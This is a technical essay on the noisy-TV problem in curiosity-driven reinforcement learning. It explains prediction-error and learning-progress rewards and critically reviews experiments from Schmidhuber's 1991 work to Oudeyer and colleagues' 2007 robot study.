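# Curiosity-driven agents and unpredictable distractors: what the experiments from 1991 to 2026 showed

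## How prediction-error curiosity works and why randomness should attract it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards.

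In most applications, the task supplies the reward, such as points in a game or +1 at the exit of a maze. This is called *extrinsic* reward. When it is rare, an agent that begins by acting at random may never receive any, and then it has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is to add *intrinsic* reward, which the learning system computes for itself. Prediction-error curiosity gives the agent intrinsic reward whenever it meets something it failed to predict. Its best-known weakness is the *noisy-TV problem*, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random images, never learns to predict them, and so never has a reason to look away. The argument requires more conditions than the thought experiment mentions.

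### The reward formula

Beside its policy, a curious agent of this kind has a *forward model*, a neural network that takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts what the agent will observe next. Predicting every pixel is difficult and mostly beside the point, so the usual practice is to condense each image into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*, and to predict those. Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $\phi(x)$ for the features of an observation. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, set the intrinsic reward to

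$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1})\big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\phi}$ is the forward model's prediction and $\eta$ is a positive scaling factor. To compute it, subtract the prediction from the outcome feature by feature, square the differences and add them up. The policy trains on the sum of this number and any extrinsic reward. The forward model trains on the same experience to make the error small. So the two halves of the system pull against each other: the policy seeks out transitions that the model gets wrong, and in going there the agent gathers the data that lets the model get them right.

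Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, give a more general form,

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

which goes by the name of *surprisal*. The less probability the model assigned to what actually happened, the larger the reward. Squared error is the special case in which the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, because the logarithm of a bell curve is, up to constants, minus the squared distance from its centre.

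### Why the reward fades in some places and stays in others

Suppose the same action in the same place always leads to the same result. With repeated visits, the forward model learns to predict that result, so the prediction error and the intrinsic reward both fall towards zero. The agent then gets more intrinsic reward by going somewhere it knows less well, which is what the designers wanted.

If the result is random, the best any model can do under squared error is predict the average outcome. Actual outcomes will still vary around that average however long training lasts, so the expected error settles at the variance of the outcome, measured in whatever features the system uses. This is the *irreducible error*. In the surprisal form, the minimum is the entropy of the transition (a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are). Burda and colleagues conclude in the large-scale study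 that an agent with a perfect forward model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, put the same point with a standard decomposition from statistics. Let $y$ be the next observation, $\bar{y}$ its true average given the current one, and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat{y}-\bar{y}\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{y}-\mathbb{E}\hat{y}\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

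Bias is the systematic part of prediction error, which arises when a model cannot represent the truth. Variance is the part that comes from the particular experience the model trained on, and it shrinks as experience grows. An exploring agent should go where variance is large, but it observes only the total error, which noise alone can make large.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues produced this error floor by training an ordinary squared-error network on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the identical image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The network could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so those pairs kept producing much larger intrinsic rewards than the predictable ones.

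Two terms from statistics recur throughout this literature. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove; *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, count both among four causes of prediction error. The other two are a model that is too limited or lacks some necessary piece of information, and a training process that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the epistemic part makes prediction error a sensible guide to exploration, and the formula has no way of telling it from the rest. (Rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error would avoid the difficulty in principle, since nobody improves at predicting pure noise.)

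### A television with ten channels

Take a television that jumps to one of $k$ channels at every step, each equally likely. Code each channel as a list of $k$ numbers with a 1 in that channel's place and 0 everywhere else, which is known as one-hot coding. The best prediction is then $1/k$ in every place. When a channel comes up, the prediction misses by $1-1/k$ in one place and by $1/k$ in each of the other $k-1$, so the expected squared error is

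$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 + (k-1)\frac{1}{k^2} = 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

For ten channels that is 0.9. (To keep the arithmetic clean, the intrinsic reward here is the plain squared error, without the factor $\eta/2$.)

A corridor near the television is unfamiliar at first but perfectly learnable. Its error is 2.0 on the first visit and halves with each visit after that, to 1.0 and then 0.5. The corridor's error is higher than the television's average on the first two visits and lower from the third. Its errors can never add up to more than 4.0, however many visits the agent makes, while five steps of television yield 4.5 on average.

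The effect of adding channels depends on the measure. Going from ten channels to a hundred raises the squared error only from 0.90 to 0.99 but doubles the surprisal, from 2.30 to 4.61 in natural-log units. If the features leave out the television picture, it contributes zero under either measure, so how strongly a television should attract an agent depends on the features as well as on the television.

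So far the agent has had no task. Add one: a goal 30 steps away that gives +1 and ends the episode. Assume that the route has already lost its novelty, and that the agent discounts the future at 0.99 per step, so that a reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.99^n$ of its face value. The goal is then worth $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. Let the system multiply intrinsic reward by a weight of 0.01 before adding it to the task reward. Watching forever is worth

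$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{1-0.99} = 0.90$$

and the television wins. Halve the weight to 0.005 and watching is worth 0.45, so the goal wins. The balance tips at a weight of about 0.0082. Watching for a while and then leaving is never the best plan in this set-up, because its value always lies between the two extremes.

A weight of 0.01 is realistic. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used it for five Atari games, with a weight of 1.0 on the extrinsic reward, and did no tuning. But they also divided the raw intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varies, so the 0.01 multiplies a rescaled reward. That divisor can shrink as the learnable parts of a world lose their novelty, and the same television then produces a larger intrinsic reward. The published coefficient alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the television would outweigh the task reward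 in a given experiment.

Other design choices also affect whether the agent leaves the television. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues discounted intrinsic reward at 0.99 but extrinsic reward at 0.999. With those values, the goal in the example is worth 0.97, more than the television even at a weight of 0.01. They also kept counting intrinsic reward after "game over", which makes leaving much more attractive than if the end of the episode cut off all further reward. If the agent reappears beside the television after reaching the goal, it loses only 30 steps of viewing. One visit to the goal followed by more television is then worth about 1.41, compared with 0.90 for staying put.

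All of this assumes that the agent knows about the goal. Before it finds the goal, it has never received the +1, so any positive weight on curiosity will draw it to the television unless something else unfamiliar attracts it more. New corridors can do this on early visits, and one of them may lead the agent to the goal before it settles on the television.

An agent with no other reward will therefore watch the television permanently, provided that the television is the largest source of prediction error it can reach and that training finds the best policy. An agent that also has a task may or may not do so, depending on how the two rewards are weighted, how future rewards are discounted and whether the agent has come across the goal.

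A small simulation in *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) supports this. The agent starts at one end of a row of eight states, with the only task reward at the other end, and can move left, move right or "watch TV". In two neighbouring states near the start, watching sends the agent to one of the two at random. The forward model predicts the most frequent outcome so far, so it gets every other transition right after one observation but the television right only half the time. With a scaling factor $\eta$ of 4 or more, the agent reliably settled on the television and collected almost none of the task reward. By the paper's formula, watching at $\eta = 4$ indefinitely yields an average intrinsic reward of 1 per step.

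### Who sets off the noise, and whether it is really random

A noisy television can change by itself or only when the agent presses a button. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls the first case state noise and the second action-triggered noise. The difference affects both the television's attraction for the agent and the possible defences against it.

Noise that runs by itself can attract an agent only if the agent can turn towards it and away from it. If static covered a corner of every observation, it would add roughly the same amount to the intrinsic reward everywhere, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one place to another. With a button that triggers the noise, the agent controls when it appears, and if the button works from anywhere, the agent does not need to stay near the screen.

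The button also defeats a defence that looks sound against noise the agent cannot influence. Pathak and colleagues worried about an agent watching leaves move in a breeze, because the motion is very hard to predict and doesn't matter to the agent. They therefore learned the features by training a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with that inference, so training does not push the network to represent them, and whatever the features leave out cannot generate reward. But when pressing a button changes the picture, the changed picture is good evidence that the agent pressed it, so training does push the network to represent the change. Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it. A button-operated television fits this scheme badly, because the agent controls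 when the picture changes but not what appears. Burda and colleagues put a television of this sort in their maze in August 2018.

Observations can also be unpredictable to an agent without being truly random. Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a class of models, or observations that hide part of the situation can cause the same trouble. For example, suppose a television plays a fixed but very long film and the forward model receives only the last few frames. The film isn't random, but those frames don't give the model enough information to predict what follows each cut. The cause doesn't affect the agent's behaviour as long as the error stays high, but it matters for interpreting an experiment. A larger model, a longer memory or more training might remove the attraction to the film, but none of these would remove the attraction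 to a fair coin. An experimenter who calls an error irreducible should know whether it came from true randomness or from the agent's limitations.

### Four things that "capture" can mean

Writers often say that a noisy television traps or captures a curious agent. This can mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

*Attraction* means the distractor yields high intrinsic reward. To show it, an experimenter has to record intrinsic reward separately by location or type of transition, and track it over training. The digit test of Mavor-Parker and colleagues does this, but it can show only attraction because it has no agent that makes choices.

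*Dwelling* means that the agent spends its time at the distractor. Experimenters can measure it by the share of steps near the television or the number of button presses, but they need a comparison, because an agent choosing at random among five actions would press the button on a fifth of its steps. Many instead count how many distinct states the agent visits, as Hou and colleagues did in a 3D maze with 2,176 states. Dwelling would produce low coverage, but so would bumping into walls.

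A distractor harms an agent if it lowers the agent's score on the task. Comparing a curious agent's score with and without the distractor is not enough to show that curiosity caused the harm, because the score may fall for other reasons. In the Atari games that Hou and colleagues modified, an idle action replaced the view of the game with an unrelated picture, which would handicap any agent that idles. The control is an agent without intrinsic reward, run both with and without the distractor. If its score falls as far as the curious agent's, curiosity is not the cause. This comparison can mislead when scores are already at their floor or ceiling. For example, an agent that never finds the goal in a maze without the distractor can't score any lower when the distractor is added.

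*Permanence* means that the agent keeps watching the television however long it trains. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because a run that ends with the agent still watching shows only that the watching lasted that long. A run is more convincing if it continues well after the error on the learnable parts of the world has flattened out. It also needs to continue after the agent has reached the goal at least a few times, because finding the goal can reverse the preference, as the arithmetic above shows. The eight-state world of Lidayan and colleagues comes close to this standard, partly because its forward model has nothing left to learn about most transitions after one observation of each. In a 3D maze with image observations, an agent may need many millions of steps to reach the same stage.

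## 1990 and 1991: Schmidhuber's warning and the experiment behind it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, proposed in 1990 that a learning system should be rewarded for its own prediction errors. In 1991 he published an objection to that proposal, a new reward meant to meet the objection, and an experiment with the new reward. The objection describes what is now called the noisy-TV problem. The experiment compared the new reward with random exploration, not with the old reward, so it gives little evidence about what the old reward would have done.

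### A controller that gets bored

The idea grew out of a practical problem with agents that learn a model of the world while acting in it. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, describes two neural networks. A *controller* chooses the actions, and a *model* learns to predict the controller's next inputs, including special ones that register pain or reward. If the model predicts pain, the training procedure works backwards through the model to calculate which changes to the controller would reduce it. The two networks can train at the same time, but then the controller may settle on whatever looks best according to a model that is still poor. It repeats the same actions, so the model never gets data about the alternatives and the system stays stuck.

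Schmidhuber's conference paper from the same period, *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, calls this "deadlock". One way out is to let the controller learn how random its actions should be. Another, which Schmidhuber considers more sophisticated, is to give the controller extra reinforcement whenever the model's expectations don't match reality, which gives it a reason to try the actions it has neglected.

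The paper usually cited for this design is *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). Its successor, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), summarises how it worked. The controller seeks out situations that the model predicts badly, gets "bored" with them as the model improves, and moves on. In the implementation, an extra output unit learned to predict the size of the model's current error, and the controller's goal was to produce actions that activated this unit. The controller therefore pursued expected error, whereas the formula of Pathak and colleagues rewards each error after it occurs. This makes little difference at a source of noise, where the expected error is also high.

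### The warning

Boredom sets in only if the model improves. In a random environment the model may not improve, so Schmidhuber concludes that the controller "will focus on parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". He also worries about parts of the world that are learnable but difficult. To master the easy parts first, a system needs to estimate how hard each part will be to learn, and it can't get that estimate from the size of the current error.

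The paper reports no run in which an error-seeking agent encounters a source of randomness, so the claim rests entirely on the reasoning above.

That reasoning is a sound argument that the controller would be drawn to the noise. To conclude that it would stay there, we must also assume that it could learn to exploit this reward, and the 1990 controller wasn't obviously a reliable learner. Schmidhuber lists its weaknesses in a retrospective, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010). The controller's training method could leave it in a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, and its training signal came from a model that was itself constantly changing. These weaknesses might have kept it from settling on the noise, just as they might have made it fail at any other task.

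The word "will" is also too strong for an agent that has a task. The first design mixed curiosity with other kinds of reinforcement, and the outcome then depends on the relative sizes of the rewards, as in the example of the television and the goal 30 steps away.

### Rewarding the change in expected error

In the 1991 paper, Schmidhuber describes two ways an agent can waste training time: exploring what its model already predicts well, and exploring where the model is unlikely to improve. Rewarding prediction error discourages only the first. His solution still uses a network that predicts the model's error, but rewards the controller for changes in that prediction.

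The system in Schmidhuber's design has four parts. The world model $M$ predicts the next input from the current input and action. A controller $A$ picks actions, and a module $Q$ estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The *confidence module* $C$ gets the same information as $M$ and learns either the probability that $M$ is wrong or the expected size of its error, for the whole prediction or for each component separately. In the experiment, $C$ predicted the absolute difference between $M$'s single output and the correct value.

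Each time step then goes as follows.

1. The agent takes the action that $A$ prefers or, with a set probability, a random one.
2. $M$ predicts the outcome, and the agent observes what actually happens. $M$ adjusts so as to predict better in similar situations, and $C$ adjusts its estimate of $M$'s error.
3. The system compares $C$'s estimate for this situation before and after the adjustment. A fall in the estimated error gives positive curiosity reward and a rise gives negative reward. The system adds any external reward to this.
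4. *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement-learning method due to Watkins, updates the value of the action just taken, using the reward and the value of the state that followed. $A$ then shifts towards the action with the highest value.

Write $o_C(t)$ for $C$'s estimate before the adjustment and $\bar{o}_C(t)$ for its estimate afterwards. The curiosity reward is the difference

$$\Delta o_C(t) = o_C(t) - \bar{o}_C(t)$$

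and from time $t_0$ the controller's curiosity goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\sum_{t \ge t_0} \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\,\Delta o_C(t+1)\Big\}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Since the goal is a sum over future steps, the agent can learn to cross a stretch of well-known territory to reach a place where its model still has something to learn.

In the earlier example of the ten-channel television and the unfamiliar corridor, suppose that $C$ keeps a separate estimate of $M$'s error for each, starts both estimates at 2.0, and moves an estimate halfway towards each new error. The corridor's errors of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 then produce rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375, and the total approaches 2.0 with further visits. The television's error is 0.9 every time (assuming $M$ already gives each channel its proper one-in-ten chance), which produces rewards of 0.55, 0.275,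 0.1375 and so on, with a total approaching 1.1. The old reward gave the television 0.9 per step forever, whereas the new reward's undiscounted total for any place is $C$'s first estimate for that place minus its last.

On the first visit, the television yields more reward than the corridor because $C$ starts by overestimating the television's error and then corrects itself. The reward doesn't distinguish an improvement in $M$ from a correction in $C$. If both estimates had started at zero, the totals would have been 0 for the corridor and −0.9 for the television. Schmidhuber's algorithm starts $C$ at random, so some of the agent's early preferences will reflect only $C$'s starting values.

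Most random sources produce errors that vary between visits, which push $C$'s estimate up and down indefinitely. The agent is penalised for rises as much as it is rewarded for falls, so the rewards cancel on average once the estimate has settled.

Schmidhuber also sketches a version without $C$. In its place, a network $H$ learns to predict how much $M$'s output for a given input will change when $M$ learns from the outcome, and the reward is the absolute value of $H$'s prediction. Suppose $M$ has settled on 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. Heads pushes its output up a little and tails pushes it down by the same amount. $H$ learns slowly, so it learns the average change, which is zero, and the agent gets no reward for flipping the coin. Averaging the absolute values of the changes instead would reward the agent for flipping the coin forever.

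Rewards of this family later became known as *learning progress*.

### The experiment with 100 states

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments for the 1991 paper. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The environment reacted to the agent's actions, partly at random and partly according to fixed rules, and $M$ had to predict these reactions. All four parts of the system were neural networks trained by back-propagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error.

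Schmidhuber measured the model's error as the sum of squared differences between its predictions and the correct values for the deterministic reactions, the only ones that exploration could help it predict. With the curiosity reward, this error fell up to 10 times faster than with random search. Schmidhuber's explanation is that the curious system soon found the states where the model could still improve and began to concentrate on them, while random search kept wasting time in the others.

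That is a large effect, but it is hard to interpret because the paper gives only the best case ("up to"), with no typical figure, number of runs or measure of spread. It also doesn't give the share of random states, which strongly affects the speed-up. Compared with a random search that visits all 100 states equally often, an agent that visits only the learnable ones collects useful examples ten times as fast if 10 are learnable, but only twice as fast if 50 are. The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no visit counts to support it.

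The bigger gap is that the experiment had no third agent rewarded for raw error. Such an agent might have spent its time on the random states and learned more slowly than random search, as Schmidhuber warned. Or it might have done nearly as well as the improvement-seeking agent, if errors in the learnable states stayed larger than the noise for most of the run. The tenfold speed-up is compatible with both outcomes. It is evidence that rewarding improvement beats random search in a partly random world, but the experiment did not test the warning, which still rested on argument alone.

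Comparing the two published designs wouldn't have settled the matter, because they differ in more than the reward. The first used recurrent networks (networks with internal feedback, which lets them remember earlier inputs) and trained its controller through the model. The second used Q-learning and a less powerful predictor. In the 2010 retrospective, Schmidhuber remarks that the new reward could be combined with the older learning method but nobody had yet done so. A clean test would keep the 1991 system and alter only the third step, rewarding the agent with $C$'s estimate itself rather than the change in it. The experimenter would then count visits to the random states for both agents and for random search.

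### Two technical reports and a reconstruction

Someone in Munich may have run this test. The conference papers are short and refer to technical reports for details. FKI-126-90 (1990) describes the earlier work, and FKI-149-91 (April 1991) covers the world with 100 states. No readable copy of either report seems to be available, so it is unclear whether either contains the missing comparison.

The indirect evidence suggests not. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* refers to FKI-126-90 and a companion report for the full details of its experiments. In one, a network had to learn to behave like a flip-flop, a simple memory device, and 20 of 30 runs produced an acceptable solution in under a million steps. In the others, a controller balanced a pole on a cart. The descriptions don't mention a curiosity reward. In one of the pole-balancing tasks, the best results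 came from giving the controller an exact mathematical model of the cart, which would make no prediction errors for a curiosity reward to use.

Schmidhuber's retrospectives compare the improvement rewards tested in FKI-149-91 only with random exploration. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) reports that a curious system's model can improve much faster than one trained by random exploration. The 2010 retrospective says much the same and calls the 1991 environment a "simple toy world". Both also explain why rewarding raw error is a mistake in noisy environments, but neither cites a run in which an error-seeking agent got stuck.

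The retrospectives aren't fully reliable about the experiments, however. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), Schmidhuber writes that all the earlier work, which includes the 1990 design, also showed curiosity speeding up the collection of external reward. In 2010 he claims this only for the work from 1991 onwards. The 1991 conference paper reports no results on external reward. The technical report may include some, along with other things the conference paper leaves out.

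An informal 2026 reconstruction in code, cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, uses a set-up of its own because its developers couldn't obtain FKI-149-91 in full either. At each step the agent picks one of three regions. The first has 4 fixed values to learn, the second produces random values, and the third has 128 fixed values, which take much longer to learn. The reward is the recent fall in the model's squared error. In the main run of 5,000 steps, the agent made 43% of its visits to the large learnable region, 33% to the random one and 24% to the easy one. This order held for all ten random seeds.

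The developers present this order as the expected result, but an agent choosing among three regions at random would also spend 33% of its time on the noise. The reconstruction's agent spends this much time there because its reward differs from Schmidhuber's. The reconstruction sets the reward to zero whenever the error rises, so the agent is rewarded when the error at the random region falls by chance but not penalized when it rises by chance. Schmidhuber's formula counts both. How a system measures improvement can therefore undo much of the protection that the principle offers, and in another test from 2026 a learning-progress reward did worse than random exploration.

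The reconstruction has no error-seeking agent, and adding one might not have shown it getting stuck in the random region within 5,000 steps. At the end of the main run, the model's error was still 0.77 in the large learnable region, against 0.26 in the random one. An agent that went where the error was highest would have chosen the learnable region then and for much of the run before it. The same thing could have happened in 1991 if the comparison was short.

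### How a warning became a finding

In his retrospectives, Schmidhuber presents the problem as one he pointed out himself. The 2005 paper says that rewarding raw error "sometimes may be inappropriate", which is milder than the "will focus" of 1991. In 2006 he writes that the first design "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The 2010 paper calls the agent's attraction to noise a drawback of the approach. Elsewhere it illustrates the remedy, which is to reward improvement, with an imaginary world where red boxes contain patterns the agent can learn and blue boxes contain white noise. An agent rewarded this way only has to learn to open the next red box.

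In both 2005 and 2006, Schmidhuber writes that noise led to wildly varying targets for the predictor but did not change it much in the long run, and that a second network was able to learn this. The 1991 conference paper reports no such measurement, although the past tense makes the passage sound like an experimental result. The 2010 retrospective puts most of the same sentence in the present tense, as a general statement about how the system works. The passage also concerns the improvement-seeking agent, so it couldn't show that an error-seeking one gets stuck.

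Mavor-Parker and colleagues go further and write, in their survey of earlier work, that the noisy-TV problem "quickly emerged" when this naive approach was used in stochastic environments. They cite Schmidhuber's 1991 work, evidently *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, since they credit the same work with the first solution, a reward for prediction errors that shrink over time. A reader would naturally conclude that Schmidhuber had run an error-seeking agent in a random environment and watched it get stuck. Their introduction also cites the 1991 work alongside Burda and colleagues (2018) for the claim that an unpredictable transition will trap a curious agent, without distinguishing argument from experiment. The conclusions of Mavor-Parker and colleagues don't depend on this history, because they ran error-seeking agents beside a source of noise themselves.

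## 1995 to 2017: early tests with random regions and noisy images

Researchers had placed an error-seeking agent near a source of noise long before Mavor-Parker and colleagues did. The earliest clear case is a simulated robot from 2007, though an older one may exist. Its designers measured how well the robot learned, but not how much time it spent on the noise. Experiments in 1995 and 2012 had random states but no error-seeking agent, so they did not test Schmidhuber's warning. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues covered part of an agent's view with noise, and an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels did much worse at its task. But that agent saw the same amount of noise wherever it went, so the result is weaker evidence for the noisy-TV problem than it looks.

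### Random states without an error-seeking agent

In Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment, time spent in the random parts of the world was wasted, and the measure of success excluded those parts. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (1995), Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead had their agent estimate the probability of every outcome of every action, so the random part of the world held most of what there was to learn.

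Their smaller world is a row of ten states with ten actions. In the first nine states, nine of the actions do nothing and the tenth moves the agent one state along. In the last state, every action sends the agent to one of the ten states at random. The agent estimates each probability by counting how often each outcome has followed each action, and its reward is the amount by which the latest observation changes those estimates:

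$$D(t) = \sum_k \big|\,p^*_k(t+1) - p^*_k(t)\,\big|$$

Here $p^*_k$ is the estimated probability that the chosen action leads to state $k$. If the agent has tried an action $c$ times and then sees an outcome whose estimated probability is $p$, the formula gives a reward of $2(1-p)/(c+1)$. If the outcome was certain, $p$ is 1 and the reward is zero. In the random state $p$ is about 0.1, so the reward is roughly 0.018 on the hundredth try and 0.0018 on the thousandth. An agent rewarded for squared error would get about 0.9 every time, as with the ten-channel television.

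Schmidhuber's 1991 reward relied on rises and falls cancelling out. Storck and colleagues instead counted every change as positive, so their reward fades only because each new observation shifts an average less than the previous observation did. They also tried two rewards based on information theory, which fade at the same rate.

The only comparison was with an agent that chose at random. In the small world, the curious agent did worse than the random one for about the first 8,000 steps. After 16,384 steps, its total error (a standard measure of the distance between estimated and true probabilities) was 2.44, against 4.11 for the random agent. After 262,144 steps, it was 0.35 against 1.07. These results are for the reward based on changes in entropy, but the simple formula above did about as well.

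The gap was far larger in a version with 100 states and 100 actions. Storck and colleagues counted the steps until the entropy of the agent's estimates reached 459, close to the true total of 460.5. Random search needed 1.6 billion steps, and the curious agent needed 26 million.

Most of this advantage probably comes from travel time. In the large world, a random agent moves along the row only once in a hundred steps, so it spends about one step in 5,000 in the random state. An agent that always heads straight back would spend about one in 50 there. An error-seeking agent would have learned to make the same trip, because its predictions also fail in the random state, so it would have gathered the same data and seemed to succeed. The two kinds of agent would behave differently only after they had learned the probabilities well, and by then nothing else in this world is left to learn. So the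 experiment could hardly have shown any harm from the noise, even with an error-seeking agent.

Storck and colleagues do mention a different kind of harm from curiosity. In additional experiments from 1994, it helped the agent collect external reward in one environment but slowed it down in another. Schmidhuber's 2006 survey lists their 1995 paper among the work showing that curiosity can help agents collect external reward faster, but omits the environment where curiosity slowed the agent down.

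In 2012, Lopes, Lang and colleagues, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, put noisy states between an agent and its goal. They begin from an identity that makes the weakness of prediction error exact. If $T$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $\hat{T}$ the model's estimate, the expected surprisal is

$$\mathrm{PE} = \mathrm{KL}\big(T\,\|\,\hat{T}\big) + H(T)$$

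The first term measures how far the model is from the truth, and learning can bring it to zero. The second is the entropy of the outcome, which is irreducible and which the agent doesn't know in advance. Lopes and colleagues therefore measure how much the last ten observations improved the model's predictions, and reward the agent for visiting places where that improvement is still large.

Their test world is a grid of 25 states with five actions, a reward of +1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 in some states. The best route goes around the noisy states, which lie on the shortest route. Over 20 runs, Lopes and colleagues tracked how far each agent's policy fell short of the best one. The comparison agents were R-MAX, which treats a state as worth exploring until it has visited it a fixed number of times; BEB, whose bonus shrinks with every visit; and an agent that mostly follows its current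 best plan but sometimes acts at random.

When R-MAX and BEB had correct information about how noisy each state was, the two learning-progress agents needed only moderately more steps than they did to find the best policy. When that information was wrong, R-MAX and BEB failed to find the best policy, but the learning-progress agents still found it.

None of these agents seeks prediction error, and R-MAX and BEB could not have become stuck in the noise, because their bonuses run out with repeated visits, whatever the outcomes. They failed partly because they left the noisy states before they had enough data to estimate the probabilities, and spent too long in states they already knew.

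Lopes and colleagues reported drawing outcome probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1 for the noisy states and 1.0 for the ordinary ones. In the usual convention, a smaller parameter concentrates the probability on fewer outcomes, which would make the "noisy" states the more predictable ones. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but it leaves the amount of noise uncertain and makes the result harder to interpret.

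The other detail is a safety margin added to the measured improvement, proportional to the spread of the model's losses over all the outcomes observed so far for that state and action. At a state with two outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that spread settles at about 0.66. The formula as printed therefore brings back a small permanent reward for some kinds of noise, although the agents still found the best policy in this grid.

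### A robot that set off its own noise

*Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2004) first described the simulated robot, which has two wheels and shares a room with a toy. At each step the robot sets its wheel speeds and emits a sound, then tries to predict its distance from the toy. The toy's behaviour depends on the pitch of the sound, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the lowest third of that range, the toy moves at random. In the middle third it stands still, so the distance depends on how the robot drives, and predicting it takes some learning. In the highest third the toy jumps to the robot, so the distance is always close to zero.

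The robot's actions trigger this noise, as they do in the experiment with a television and remote control fourteen years later. The robot can start the noise from anywhere in the room and stop it by changing its own pitch.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's own robot sought learning progress. It divided its experience into regions, such as sounds below a certain pitch, and gave each region its own predictor and its own record of errors. The reward for acting in region $i$ was the recent fall in that region's average error,

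$$LP_i(t) = \bar{e}_i(t-\tau) - \bar{e}_i(t)$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed delay. The separate records matter. With a single record for everything, a robot could bump into walls at random, which produces large errors, and then stop and stare at the wall, which produces small ones. The average error falls each time it stops, and the robot collects a reward without learning anything.

In 2004 they argued that a robot seeking the most unpredictable situations might end up in chaotic ones, but they didn't build such a robot for comparison. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built one for *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They kept the toy and its three bands of sound and compared three robots. One chose the action with the greatest expected learning progress, another chose at random, and the third, called MAX, chose the action with the largest expected prediction error.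 MAX was otherwise identical to the learning-progress robot, so the experiment provided the comparison missing from the 1991 experiment.

Each robot considered a list of possible actions and took the one with the highest expected value for the next step, without planning further ahead. The controller in Schmidhuber's 1990 design might have been too poor a learner to exploit the noise, but this doubt does not apply to MAX, which had no controller to train. If MAX's recorded errors were largest for low-pitched sounds, it would choose low-pitched sounds, apart from a fixed share of random actions.

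Every 100 actions, Oudeyer and colleagues paused learning and tested each robot's predictions on a separate set of examples from the middle band, the part of the world with something substantial to learn. At first the random robot improved fastest, because a third of its actions fell in that band. The learning-progress robot began with the easy band, moved to the middle one after about 3,000 actions and then spent 85% of its time there. Over 100 repetitions, its error levelled off after 4,583 actions on average, compared with 11,980 for the random robot.

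Oudeyer and colleagues give no such averages for MAX, only a curve from a typical run. They conclude that learning progress beat both alternatives, and they attribute MAX's slow start to the time it spent in "uninteresting situations". But they plot the time spent in each band only for the learning-progress robot, so their account of where MAX spent its time is an inference.

The inference is still a good one. In the learning-progress robot's records, the error for the random band rose to a plateau while the errors for the other two bands fell, so a robot choosing the largest error from such records would choose the random band. MAX's early results also support the inference. Early on, MAX learned the middle band more slowly than the random robot did, but it should have learned that band faster if it had concentrated on it. It also had no reason to stay in the easy band, where errors were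 soon close to zero, which leaves the random band.

The 2007 experiment provides direct evidence that the random band attracted MAX, because the band kept producing the largest errors. It also provides some evidence of harm, measured by what the robot failed to learn, since it had no external task. MAX very likely dwelt on the band, but Oudeyer and colleagues could have settled this by counting its low-pitched sounds. The design implies that the attraction lasts as long as the random band keeps the largest average error. Whether it would last is harder to predict for an agent that weighs distant rewards or also has a task.

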